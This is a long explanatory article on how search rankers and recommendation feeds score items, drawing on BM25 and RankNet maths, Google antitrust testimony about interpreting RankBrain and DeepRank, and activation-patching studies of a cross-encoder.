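# How far learned ranking and self-updating recommendation systems can be understood

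## How learned ranking works and what it means to understand it

A ranking system puts a collection of items in order for one person at one moment. Search engines rank web pages in answer to a query. Recommendation feeds on services such as YouTube, TikTok and X rank videos or posts without a query, using what the service has recorded about the person. In both cases, software gives each item a numerical score and sorts the items by score. The collection may contain billions of items while the person sees perhaps ten, so the order largely determines what people read and watch, and which authors and sellers find an audience.

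For the first decades of computer search, engineers wrote the scoring rules themselves. Such a rule is a hand-built function, meaning that people chose its form and can read it, even if they fitted some of its numbers to data. Since the 2000s, companies have used learned rankers for much of this work. These are scoring functions that a training program fits to data, such as human ratings of search results or records of clicks. Liu's (2009) survey of the field describes the task as automatically constructing a ranking model from training data, so that the model can sort new objects by relevance, preference or importance. Some companies now also run self-updating systems, in which an automated process changes the parameters, design or training goal after launch.

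Engineers can check a hand-built ranking function by reading it, but they cannot check a learned ranker with millions of parameters this way. Regulators, publishers and the companies' own staff still ask why a page dropped or what a feed promotes. How well anyone can answer depends on how these systems work and on what counts as an answer.

### One request, step by step

When someone types a query such as "quebec hotel" into a search engine, software first corrects the spelling and adds equivalent terms. For example, Google's system expands "umass" to "University of Massachusetts", according to the Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes from the US antitrust case over Google's search business.

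The next step is retrieval, which uses relatively little computation to pick out some hundreds or thousands of candidates, because no company can run an elaborate model over billions of pages in a fraction of a second. The traditional tool is an inverted index, a table that lists the pages containing each word. A newer method uses a trained model to turn the query and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and fetches the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A feed has no query, so it needs other sources of candidates. X says its For You feed draws them from the accounts a person follows and from a global pool of posts.

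The system then computes signals for every candidate. A signal is a measured or predicted quantity used in ranking, such as how well a page's text matches the query, how many other pages link to it, or how often earlier searchers clicked on it. A scoring function combines each candidate's signals into a single score, and the system sorts the candidates by score.

The order is still provisional, because each score applies to one item but some requirements apply to the whole list. For example, an engineer may not want eight of the ten results to come from the same booking site. Re-ranking components make these adjustments (Google's engineers call theirs Twiddlers). The system then displays the page and logs what it showed and what the person clicked. Those logs often become training data, which creates a feedback loop in which the ranker's output shapes the data it is next trained on.

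Ranking takes several steps, so even a complete explanation of the scoring function may not explain why a result is missing from the first page. A hotel in Quebec, for example, might be missing because its website uses only the word "auberge" and the index never returned it as a candidate. It might have been a candidate but scored badly. Or it might have scored well, but a re-ranking rule dropped it because it was the third listing from one site.

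### BM25, a function people can read

The best-known hand-built function in search is BM25, which researchers in London developed in the early 1990s for an experimental system called Okapi. Google's own traditional approach was in the same style, according to the Department of Justice notes. For a query Q and a document D, BM25 adds up one contribution from each query term t:

score(D, Q) = sum over t of IDF(t) × tf / (tf + K)

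K = k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl)

IDF(t) = log( (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

Here tf, the term frequency, is the number of times t occurs in D, dl is the length of D, and avdl is the average document length in the collection. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain t. The engineer sets the constants k₁ and b.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is in a collection. Suppose that in a million documents, 1,000 contain "quebec" and 50,000 contain "hotel". With natural logarithms, "quebec" has an IDF of 6.9 and "hotel" has an IDF of 2.9. A match on "quebec" therefore counts for more than twice as much as a match on "hotel", which makes sense because it rules out more documents.

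The fraction tf / (tf + K) determines how much repetition of a term counts. For a document of average length with k₁ = 1.5, K is also 1.5, so one occurrence gives 0.40, two give 0.57, three give 0.67, ten give 0.87 and a hundred give 0.985. The value rises by less with each occurrence and never reaches 1, which researchers call saturation. The designers assumed that a document either is or is not about a term, and that each occurrence is evidence that can bring a reader close to certainty but never all the way. The exact formula this implies is messy and depends on quantities nobody can observe, so they substituted a simple curve of the same shape.

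Dividing the counts by document length is fair when a document is long because its author is wordy, but not when it is long because it covers more. The constant b, between 0 and 1, sets a compromise by controlling how much the function corrects for length. With b = 0.75, three occurrences of a term give 0.38 in a document four times the average length, compared with 0.67 in one of average length.

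Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, illustrate the parts with toy documents. Adding another "Quebec" to the sentence "Quebec is a small city in Canada" should raise its score for the query "Quebec". Adding a sentence about papaya ice cream to a document on Quebec should lower the score, because the document gets longer without becoming more relevant.

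Suppose two pages of average length compete for the query "quebec hotel". Page X has "quebec" once and "hotel" ten times. Page Y has "quebec" three times and "hotel" once. X scores 6.9 × 0.40 + 2.9 × 0.87, or about 5.3. Y scores 6.9 × 0.67 + 2.9 × 0.40, or about 5.8, and wins, although X contains the query words eleven times and Y only four. Anyone can work out the reason by hand. Saturation removed most of the value of X's repeated uses of "hotel", and most of Y's score came from the rarer word, "quebec".

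An engineer can also find faults by reading the formula, without running a query. If a term occurs in more than half of all documents, the fraction inside the IDF logarithm is less than 1 and the logarithm is negative, so containing a word the person searched for lowers a document's score. Many implementations avoid this by adding 1 inside the logarithm.

Even so, part of BM25 is hard to interpret. The theory behind it gives no guidance on how to set k₁ and b, so people choose them by trying values on queries with known good answers. In a variant that weighs a page's title separately from its body, researchers tuned the weights for two tasks in a 2003 web-search evaluation. With the body's weight fixed at 1, the title's weight was 38.4 for one task and 13.5 for the other. It is easy to see that titles matter more than body text, but nobody can tell from the formula why the weight should be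 38.4.

### Fitting a ranker to ratings and clicks

Nearly every number in a learned ranker has the same status as that 38.4. The numbers are learned from examples, which companies get in two main ways. They can pay people to rate results. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010), a Microsoft researcher's overview of three widely used training methods, uses five grades of relevance. Companies can also use clicks, which are plentiful but skewed, since people click what they see first. The Department of Justice notes mention an early Google signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it. Engineers found that a link's position distorted the measure, and that using it would have reinforced the existing order.

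The obvious way to train on ratings is to have the model predict each item's grade and to penalise the squared error, but a model can have a lower error and still rank the items worse. For example, one page might be relevant, with grade 1, and four irrelevant, with grade 0. A model that gives the relevant page 0.6 and the others 0.5 has the order right, with a total squared error of 1.16. A model that gives the relevant page 0.1 and the others 0.2 puts the relevant page last, but its error is only 0.97. Ranking needs only the relative order, so researchers turned to methods that train on pairs of items.

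RankNet, which Burges and colleagues published in 2005, is the standard example. A function f takes the signals of one page and returns a score. Its inside can be anything whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, typically a neural network. For two pages i and j with scores sᵢ and sⱼ, RankNet turns the difference into a probability that i belongs above j:

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

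The constant σ sets how steeply the probability climbs as the gap between the scores widens. If the raters preferred i, the penalty, or loss, for that pair is

loss = log( 1 + e^(−σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)) )

Let σ be 1. If the model scores i two points above j, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores tie, the loss is log 2, about 0.69, so training still pushes the two scores apart. If the model scores i two points below j, the loss is 2.13, and it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the mistake beyond that. After each pair or batch of pairs, the training program works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves it slightly, and goes on to the next pair or batch. Burges pictures the result as small arrows on the pages, pointing up or down the list, with lengths that show how strongly the data push each page.

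Every line of this procedure can be inspected, but none of them describes a good page. Whatever description there is forms in the parameters as the program works through its examples, which limits what anyone can learn from the training program alone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. The loss also depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every page's score for a query would change nothing, and a single score of 7.2 has no meaning by itself.

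Choosing a loss means deciding what to value. RankNet counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, though people mostly look at the top of the page. Burges shows a ranking with thirteen wrong pairs. Moving the highest relevant page down three places and the lowest relevant page up five reduces the count to eleven, so the ranking improves by RankNet's measure. But if those two are the only relevant pages and start at positions 1 and 15, the ranking gets worse by discounted cumulative gain, a common quality measure that divides each result's credit by log(position + 1). With base-2 logarithms, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.72.

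LambdaRank, the successor method, multiplies the push on each pair by the amount the quality measure would change if the two pages swapped places. Its inventors defined these pushes directly rather than deriving them from a loss, then tested whether the finished model was at a peak of the quality measure. They did this by moving the trained parameters slightly in random directions and checking that quality fell each time. If quality falls in all 459 directions tested, one can be 99% confident that at most one direction in a hundred would improve it. Even the inventors therefore relied partly on experiment for evidence that the method optimised what they wanted.

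Some learned rankers are easy to read. A regression tree is a flow chart that a program fits to data. Each step compares a feature, such as click rate or text match, with a threshold to choose a branch, and the last branch gives the score. An engineer can follow one small tree as easily as BM25. LambdaMART, the third method in the overview, adds up the outputs of many such trees, and an ensemble of LambdaMART rankers won the main track of a 2010 ranking contest run by Yahoo. With a thousand trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, an engineer learns very little about the total from reading any single one. This difficulty comes more from the number of trees than from the fact that they were learned.

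### A feed score as a weighted sum

Feeds commonly score each post with a formula that people can only partly read. The unreadable part is a trained model, which predicts the probability that a user will take each of several actions on the post, such as liking it or replying to it. The system multiplies each probability by a readable weight that engineers chose, then adds up the results.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 1 |
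|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

If a reply counts as much as ten likes, post B outranks post A by 0.45 to 0.30. If a reply counts the same as one like, A outranks B by 0.12 to 0.09. The order switches when a reply counts as much as 2.5 likes, which an engineer, a journalist or a judge could work out. The weights are a policy expressed in plain numbers. They also rest on a proxy metric, a measurable substitute for what the company wants. Here, likes and replies stand in for satisfaction, which nobody measures directly.

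The probabilities are harder to explain than the weights. B's 0.04 chance of a reply from this person comes from a network whose parameters no one chose. If the model had predicted 0.02, B would have scored 0.25 and lost, even with the same weights. Very unequal weights make the order still more sensitive to the predictions. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads X's published code as giving a predicted "not interested" a weight of −55.72 in December 2026, against 0.708 for a like. If that reading is right, one extra percentage point on the "not interested" prediction cancels about 79 points on the like prediction. A small error in estimating a rare action could then move a post far down the feed, and no one could detect the error from the list of weights.

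### Four things one might understand

Understanding a ranker can mean at least four things. One is knowing its mechanism, or what it computes and in what steps. Another is knowing why it placed one page above another for a particular person on a particular day. A third is knowing how it behaves across many cases, such as whether it favours large sites over small ones. A fourth is knowing how it affects the people who use it and what others produce in order to rank well. Answering one of these questions often leaves the rest open.

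BM25 shows the limits of understanding a ranking system through its mechanism alone. Its formula has no hidden parts, and arithmetic can explain any single result. But knowing the formula isn't enough to determine whether BM25 tends to rank commercial health sites above government ones, because it has no term for either. That depends on how the two kinds of site are written, which words people search for, and how long the pages are. The only way to find out is to run many queries and count the results.

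With a neural ranker, we can't in practice even use the mechanism to explain a single result. An engineer who has all the parameters can recompute any score exactly, but the resulting list of multiplications, though complete and correct, doesn't help the hotel owner. A useful explanation would have to group the multiplications into parts with recognisable functions, such as counting query words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such parts by studying a network's internal computations.

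Conversely, the hotel owner can learn a reason for one page's position without knowing how the ranking system works. Suppose the owner adds the word "hotel" to the page's title and the page climbs from fourteenth place to sixth. If nothing else changed in the meantime, the missing word was a reason for the low position. The owner still wouldn't know whether the same edit would help the hotel across the street, or what happened inside the network.

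Outsiders can study behaviour across many cases in a similar way. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly counts outrage as interest and fills with posts that provoke it. This finding describes a tendency but doesn't establish why a particular angry post reached a particular reader, who may follow its author.

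The effects of ranking are even further removed from the model itself, because they happen in people. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), turning on the For You feed shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. An experiment can establish this by comparing people with the feed on and people with it off, without examining the ranking model.

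The reverse case, in which a well-understood mechanism has effects that cause trouble, is old in search. Google long used a signal that measured a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, which is among the easiest signals to understand. According to the Department of Justice notes, search engines then had to deal with large sites of useless material that advertisers built to appear in search results and carry ads, and Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response. People built these content farms because ranking well made money, and studying the link count would not have revealed them.

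In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives an example of the same gap in a social media feed. Twitter's released code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but the resulting gain in reach could be smaller than double or larger than fourfold. Reach depends on how each reader responds and on what the system then does with the response, so Narayanan calls it completely incorrect to infer that the posts reached two to four times as many people. Only the company could find out the true gain, and only if it had run an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives users different versions of a system and compares the outcomes.

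### What stays opaque to the engineer

Why people fail to understand these systems depends partly on their access and training. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company hides its methods from competitors and from people who would game them. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or follow the mathematics. The third is the scale and complexity of the models, which calculate over so many quantities at once that the steps do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as reasoning. Burrell found this third kind of opacity even in two modest examples, a network that recognises handwritten digits and a spam filter.

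Secrecy and lack of skill are largely not obstacles for an engineer on a ranking team, but scale and complexity still are. In the feed example, the engineer can look up the reply weight, change it, and work out by hand what will happen to posts A and B, but the 0.04 is nearly as obscure to the engineer as to the person scrolling. This limits what disclosure can achieve. A company that publishes well-documented code removes some of the secrecy and makes lack of skill less of an obstacle, which at best lets an outsider understand the system as well as the engineer does. Outsiders usually understand less than that, because the company withholds the trained parameters and the user data behind them.

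Burrell's scheme is about the algorithm, and it fits the mechanism and the single result better than it fits effects. Even if a feed ran on a two-line formula that everyone could read, nobody would yet know whether a year of using it would leave people angrier, or what writers would start to write once they had studied the formula. Those effects depend on how people respond, and an engineer who can see every parameter can't determine them by inspection any better than anyone else. The engineer's practical advantage is that the company can randomly assign a million users to two versions of the feed and observe the effects over time, which outsiders mostly cannot do.

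## What engineers say they understand

Some of the most detailed statements about how well engineers understand their own ranking system come from the US antitrust case over Google's search business. Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, and Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer who had worked on ranking, testified under oath in the autumn of 2023. In early 2025, during the remedies stage, Nayak and another engineer, Hyung-Jin (HJ) Kim, described the system again on two calls, and notes of both became exhibits. Their accounts broadly agree that Google long avoided ranking models its engineers could not interpret, adopted some because they worked so well, and then tried to limit what those models could determine.

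### Ranking by hand

As a matter of principle, Google made little use of machine learning in search between 2004 and 2014, a policy that changed in 2015. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), Nayak said of the earlier policy that things reliably went wrong, and that engineers who understood a ranking function could trace a failure to its cause and fix it. They let programs fit some of the parameters, but people chose the functions and knew their properties.

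Much of the older approach survived the change. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), almost every signal apart from two named RankBrain and DeepRank was still "hand-crafted" ten years later. Kim meant something specific by this. Engineers look at the data for a signal, choose a curve, often a sigmoid, and work out where its threshold should lie. A sigmoid is the S-shaped curve that RankNet uses to turn a gap between scores into a probability:

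s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − m)))

Here x is the raw measurement, m is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Suppose x counts links from trusted sites, with m = 10 and a = 0.5. A page with 6 such links scores 0.12, a page with 10 scores 0.50, and a page with 30 scores almost exactly 1. If spammers find an easy way to get ten links, an engineer can move the midpoint to 14. The ten-link page's score then drops to 0.12, while the thirty-link page's score hardly changes. Anyone on the team can predict how that change will affect the signal before making it.

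In the extreme case, an engineer picks the curve's midpoint by eye. For most signals, Google fits the curve by regression, using page content, clicks and labels from human raters. Engineers therefore design the "hand-crafted" functions, but the functions contain learned numbers, like the title weight of 38.4 in the BM25 variant.

Kim said Google works this way so that it knows what to fix if something breaks. After bad publicity, engineers can also change how a signal treats unusual cases. According to the notes, it took a great deal of work to choose the curves and thresholds for the box that offers help to people whose searches suggest they may be suicidal.

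Navboost, one of the most important signals, is simpler still. It records which results people clicked for each query over the past 13 months. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* quotes Lehman's testimony that it is "just a big table", not a machine learning system. Navboost moves pages up or down strongly when the table holds thousands of clicks for a query, but only mildly when it holds a few, because two clicks from Americans may mean little for a searcher in Australia.

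### What the deep models learned

RankBrain, the model that ended the old policy, is a neural network that reads the text of a query and a document and produces a relevance score. It improves on a table of clicks because it generalises. If it has learned that a document answers one query, it can score that document highly for a query that differs only by a synonym, even if nobody has clicked on the document for the second query. Nayak could not remember a bigger single improvement to search. The model is expensive to run, so Google applied it only to the top 20 or 30 documents.

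RankBrain treated a query as an unordered bag of words, so it could barely distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". DeepRank takes account of word order and context because it uses BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. Nayak gave the example of the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Before DeepRank, Google returned a reasonable page about filling prescriptions. Afterwards it returned a government page on whether a friend or relative can collect a patient's prescription, which is what the searcher wanted to know.

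An engineer can see that the second result is better, but explaining what the network learned that made it better is much harder. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), Lehman said that language models such as BERT pick up the structure of language and some kind of reasoning ability from text. He said it was a little hard to tell what they were doing because they were "just giant masses of numbers".

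The government's lawyer pressed Nayak on the same point in cross-examination (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). According to an internal Google newsletter, DeepRank seemed able to learn to understand language but lacked the capacity to know facts about the world. The lawyer asked whether DeepRank only understood language. Nayak suspected that it also had some world knowledge, and was confident that it had learned something of both, but said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" about either.

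Engineers have to fix DeepRank's errors by trying a remedy and measuring what happens, because they can't see the cause directly. If it gives a high score to a page with outdated advice about a drug, it may have misinterpreted the query, in which case more examples of similar wording could help. Or it may have learned an old fact from its training text, in which case it needs newer text. With a hand-built signal, an engineer could look at the curve and see which input was at fault.

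Paul Haahr, a Google ranking engineer, had made much the same distinction in 2016, when he said that engineers knew how RankBrain worked but not quite what it was doing. John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, has rejected the claim that its engineers don't know their own algorithm. Both can be right. Google's engineers know the algorithm in the sense that they designed RankBrain's network, chose its training data and decided where its score would enter the ranking. Haahr was unsure about the patterns the network had learned in training, which nobody at Google wrote.

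### Confining the models to signals

Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the case, asked Nayak how the models fit together when someone searches. Nayak replied that deep learning systems are "much harder to understand", but that Google wants to use them because they are powerful. Google therefore keeps a series of ranking functions that engineers understand, and feeds the models' outputs into them as signals. The functions balance these outputs against each other and against other signals, such as page quality. Nayak claimed that this preserves "a modicum of control" and of understandability.

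According to the Department of Justice notes of Nayak's 2025 call, he searched for "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging window that listed the ten web results, with each result's total score and its score on every top-level signal. The window could also compare any two results signal by signal.

Two design choices make these scores easier to read. The first is that a top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of simpler, raw signals:

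T = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + …

Each raw signal therefore contributes separately to T. If w₁ is 2, doubling r₁ adds 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, to T, whatever the other signals are. In a neural network that mixes all its inputs, the effect of doubling one input can depend on all the others.

Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, meaning that a rise in a signal always moves a page's ranking in the same direction, other things being equal. If a good page ranks too low, an engineer can look for the signal on which it scores badly, without having to consider whether it has too much of something that usually helps.

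An invented example shows how far this takes the engineer. Suppose that the total is simply the sum of four signals.

| | Text match | Clicks | Page quality | DeepRank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 10.4 |
| Page B | 3.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 |

Page A leads 9.3 to 8.6 on the first three signals, but DeepRank puts page B on top. The engineer knows which signal decided the order and could reduce its weight, but the table doesn't explain why DeepRank scored B higher. Monotonicity doesn't explain this either, because it applies to the DeepRank score as a whole. Adding the word "hotel" to a page might raise or lower that score, and the engineer would have to run the model to find out.

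The claim that deep models supply "only" signals is weaker than it sounds. If it is true, no single network decides everything, and engineers can reduce a signal's influence in an emergency. But Nayak accepted that these signals may be very powerful, and a powerful signal can decide the order of closely matched results. How much of the ranking engineers can explain depends on how often that happens.

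The models also help determine which documents appear in the table. A third deep model at Google, RankEmbed, retrieves documents by comparing embeddings. Nayak testified that it adds a few documents to those the traditional index finds. A document that neither method retrieves has no row in the table for an engineer to inspect.

Kim described eDeepRank, a Google system meant to break signals based on language models into more transparent components. According to the notes of Nayak's call, Google found that it could decompose DeepRank's signals into ones resembling the traditional signals, and that combining the two kinds gave better results.

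If this works, it is the most important claim in either set of notes, because an engineer could split page B's 2.6 into, say, 1.0 for matching words, 0.9 for matching synonyms and 0.7 for something else. But the labels could be wrong for a particular page. A component that usually rises and falls with synonym matches might respond to something different on this page, and the engineer would have to test for that. The 0.7 would remain unexplained. Kim admitted to not knowing much about the details of eDeepRank, and the statement that signals "resemble" familiar ones doesn't specify how closely. The notes are good evidence that Google wanted a more readable DeepRank, but how readable it became is uncertain because the evidence for that is weak.

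### Deciding by experiment

Google's engineers don't have to understand a change fully before launching it, because they can measure what it does. Their main measure is a score called information satisfaction, or IS, which comes from people who rate search results. Nayak described sets of around 15,000 queries whose results raters have already judged. An engineer runs these queries through the altered system to get a new IS score. Raters need to judge only the results they have not seen before. A chart at the trial showed 616,386 such experiments. Google also mixes the results of two versions into a single list for real users and looks at which version's results they click.

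In 2017, Google considered cutting Navboost's records from 18 months to 13. Engineers found no meaningful change in search quality, so they made the cut, which left the system with less data to process. Although Navboost is only a table, nobody could have learned this by reading its code, because the result depended on how much the older clicks added to everything else Google knew.

These tests give engineers a good view of average behaviour, even for models they can't read. They also make engineers dependent on the measures. Lehman told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that IS could not capture every aspect of search quality and sometimes conflicted with live experiments, and that there were "a lot of little games" engineers could play to raise a metric without making search more useful.

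Navboost promotes pages that people clicked in the past. Although the system is easy to describe, two experienced engineers disagreed about what its test results meant. Alexander Grushetsky, a colleague of Lehman's, had written in an email that Navboost alone did more for clicks than the rest of ranking. Lehman agreed that this was true but called it deceptive, because people tend to click the same pages again, which made the test almost circular. If a poor page has a tempting title, people click it, Navboost moves it up, and it gets more clicks. An experiment that counts clicks then records a success even though search has gotten worse.

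Clicks can also become harder to interpret when other teams change the results page. Lehman described clicks as a way of having people read for computers, which for years could not really read documents themselves. But if the page is crowded or its previews are unclear, engineers can't tell why people act as they do. Lehman once gave a presentation to persuade Google's designers of this, because the connection between page layout and ranking was not widely appreciated at the company.

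In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government's lawyer read to Nayak from an exhibit, a 2019 Google presentation on BERT. It warned that rapid progress was straining evaluation, and that users might have years of experience with a topic that raters had only a few minutes to grasp. Nayak agreed that a system with a high IS score might not be better for actual users, but said that across all users higher scores did go with better search, because people searched more when IS improved. That supports using IS to judge average quality, but it is weaker evidence for specialised searches, where raters are most likely to miss errors and engineers cannot check for them by reading the model.

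### What Google stood to gain

Google had reasons to emphasize clever engineering when describing its system. One issue at the 2023 trial was how much its search quality depended on the enormous volume of user data it collected, and its opponents were emphasizing that scale. When Google's lawyer asked Nayak about trends in that data, he answered that newer models needed less and less of it.

By 2025 the question was whether Google would have to share data with competitors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice notes, Kim argued repeatedly that the right curves and thresholds were difficult to find but that a rival could easily work them out from Google's click and query data. Describing signals as simple functions crafted over many years helps that argument. Kim was speaking on a call with an expert, consultants and Google's own lawyers. The list of participants includes nobody from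 the government, and the call, unlike the trial testimony, had no cross-examination.

Kim's comparison with Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deserves the most caution because it comes from a competitor. Kim said that Microsoft built very complex systems with machine learning, which made it hard to know where to fix a problem, and that deep learning had made this worse. Kim also said that Google's approach gave it a big advantage. Kim may be right about the general difficulty, which Nayak and Lehman also described at Google. But Nayak, who had never worked at Microsoft, could only guess under cross-examination at the details of its search system, and agreed that outsiders probably would not know in detail how such systems work.

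Google did have evidence that its results were better. Nayak estimated that Google's raters had scored it three or four IS points above Bing at various times. That gap could have come from more data, a larger index, better engineers or many other things, so it doesn't show that readable signals were the cause.

The accounts also differ in places. Kim named RankBrain and DeepRank as the exceptions to hand-crafting, but the notes of Nayak's call list RankEmbed among Google's main signals trained with language models. Search Engine Roundtable reported in September 2025 that a court document described RankEmbed as a deep learning model trained on 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. It may still be true that "almost every signal" is hand-crafted, since Google uses more than a hundred raw signals, but a count doesn't show that DeepRank matters more than a minor signal.

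In 2023 Nayak testified that a version of RankEmbed using BERT was particularly helpful for rare queries, but according to the notes of the 2025 call, RankEmbed can perform poorly on them. Perhaps it finds good extra documents for rare queries when used alongside the older index but does badly when used alone. The notes might also refer to a different version. Without the company's test results, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

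The best support for the engineers' central admission is a 2019 Google presentation that predates the lawsuit. In it, staff asked whether they were handing ranking over entirely to deep learning. They answered no, giving the reason as "Still a black box, various protections to limit model." Nayak said much the same in his testimony four years later, adding that giving such a system control from end to end would be risky and would make ranking very hard to control. Google is therefore unlikely to have invented either the worry or the policy for the trial. The engineers offered their experience, but no comparison of repair times, as evidence that the protections made failures quicker to find and fix.

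### Pressure to give the models more

Lehman had doubted for years that the compromise would last. Google first used BERT to pick out short passages that answer a question, and it beat all the company's existing systems for that task combined. In a December 2018 email, Lehman warned senior colleagues that the same thing would happen to web search (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). Lehman did not recommend an immediate switch, because Google could lose significant gains from traditional methods while it waited for deep learning to take over relevance, which Lehman thought would take at least a couple of years. But ignoring BERT also seemed unwise.

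When the judge at the trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked for a forecast of the next five or ten years, Lehman guessed that search engines would come to rely largely on deep learning systems instead of user data and "all these other tricks we built up over the years". Those tricks include many of the parts that engineers can read. Lehman had also told the court that they were nice to keep because, when COVID appeared, many of Google's systems did not recognize the word or its synonyms, but the old word-matching methods still worked.

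Some of the shift Lehman predicted had already happened. Nayak testified that DeepRank was taking over more and more of what RankBrain did. Google had also used MUM, a language model with about a thousand times as many parameters as BERT, in about 90 search launches in a year. MUM was too big and slow to run on every query, so engineers used it to train smaller models for particular jobs. An engineer investigating one of those jobs has to study a small model whose behaviour came from a very large one.

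By January 2025, according to the Department of Justice notes, Google was rethinking from the ground up how it retrieves, ranks and displays search results, with a larger role for language models. One constraint was how long the models take to compute an answer. X has since gone further and removed hand-engineered features from its feed. Google's engineers were therefore describing a system that the company was already planning to change. The debugging window is useful because it divides a page's score among many signals with known meanings. If a language model replaces most of those signals, the window will still show exact numbers, but engineers will be able to explain fewer of them.

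## Experiments that trace how a ranking model computes relevance

Google's engineers could measure how DeepRank changed search results, but Nayak could not say clearly what the network had learned. Academic researchers have tried to find out what smaller rankers with public parameters have learned. They change one detail of a document, run the model again, and look for the internal parts through which the change affects the score. In one small search model, they found parts that together behave much like BM25. Recommenders often have no text to match, so researchers have studied them with a different method, and the results are less certain.

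The search model is a cross-encoder, a network that takes the query and the document together as one text and outputs a relevance score. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Its layers then update these lists using attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). For each token, an attention head calculates how much weight, or attention, to give every other token, and adds information from them in those proportions. MLPs update each token's list separately. The input begins with a special summary token, and the model calculates the score from that token's list after the last layer.

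### Copying activations between runs

A network's activations are the numbers it calculates for a particular input. In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one run into another and measure the effect on the output. *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) does this with pairs of texts, such as the toy sentence about Quebec with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end.

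Suppose the model gives the original text 2.0 and the text with the extra word 3.0 (these numbers are invented). The researchers save the activations from the run with the extra word. They then run the original text again, but replace the output of one attention head with its saved output. If the score is now 2.6, the head accounts for 0.6 of the difference:

effect = (patched score − original score) / (changed score − original score) = (2.6 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.6

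An effect of 1 means that the copied activations reproduce the whole difference, and 0 means that they reproduce none of it. The two texts must have the same number of tokens for the activations to line up. *MechIR* (2025), which introduces a software package for such experiments, therefore describes padding the original text to the length of the changed one.

This procedure finds heads that matter but not how they are connected. A head in an early layer might affect the score directly or through dozens of later heads. Path patching isolates a single route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver, in four runs:

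1. Run the original text and save all activations.
2. Run the changed text and save all activations.
3. Run the original text with the sender's activations from the changed text. Hold every other part at its original values, recalculate only the receiver, and save the result.
4. Run the original text with the receiver's new activations in place, and measure the score.

If the score moves towards the changed text's score, information about the extra "Quebec" travelled from the sender to the receiver. The researchers first treat the final score as the receiver and find the heads that feed it. They then treat those heads as the receivers and repeat this backwards until they reach the embeddings.

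Earlier studies used correlation to find BM25-like information inside similar networks, but correlation does not show whether a network uses that information. Patching provides stronger evidence because the experimenter changes the activations and observes what happens to the score.

### Inside a twelve-layer cross-encoder

Lu and colleagues studied ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, a public model trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries and passages. From 10,000 query–document pairs, they built test sets that each vary one property that BM25 accounts for.

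| Property | Change to the text about Quebec |
|---|---|
| Number of matches | Add "Quebec" at the end |
| Matches in meaning | Add "Toronto" at the end |
| Saturation | Replace "It" with "Quebec" in one sentence after another |
| Length | Add sentences on unrelated subjects |

Path patching on 2,000 random pairs revealed three groups of attention heads. The layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

Thirteen matching heads, in layers 0 to 8, connect words in the query to identical or similar words in the document. Adding up a query word's attention across the document gives a kind of term frequency that includes near matches. In these heads, attention had an average correlation of 0.50 with similarity in meaning, against 0.13 in other heads (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages, the mean score of documents with an extra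 query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

Two heads in layers 8 and 9 then spread information about the rarest query words to the rest of the query. For the query "quebec hotel", the list for "hotel" would pick up information about how well the document matches "quebec". BM25 has no such step because it scores each word separately.

Finally, four scoring heads in layer 10 pass information from the query words to the summary token. Roughly speaking, different heads attend to words of different rarity. An earlier version of the paper by Lu and colleagues reports the correlation between each head's attention and the words' inverse document frequency (IDF). The correlation is 0.88 for the head that concentrates on the rarest words, about 0.8 for two others, and only 0.21 for the fourth, because that head mostly attends to common words.

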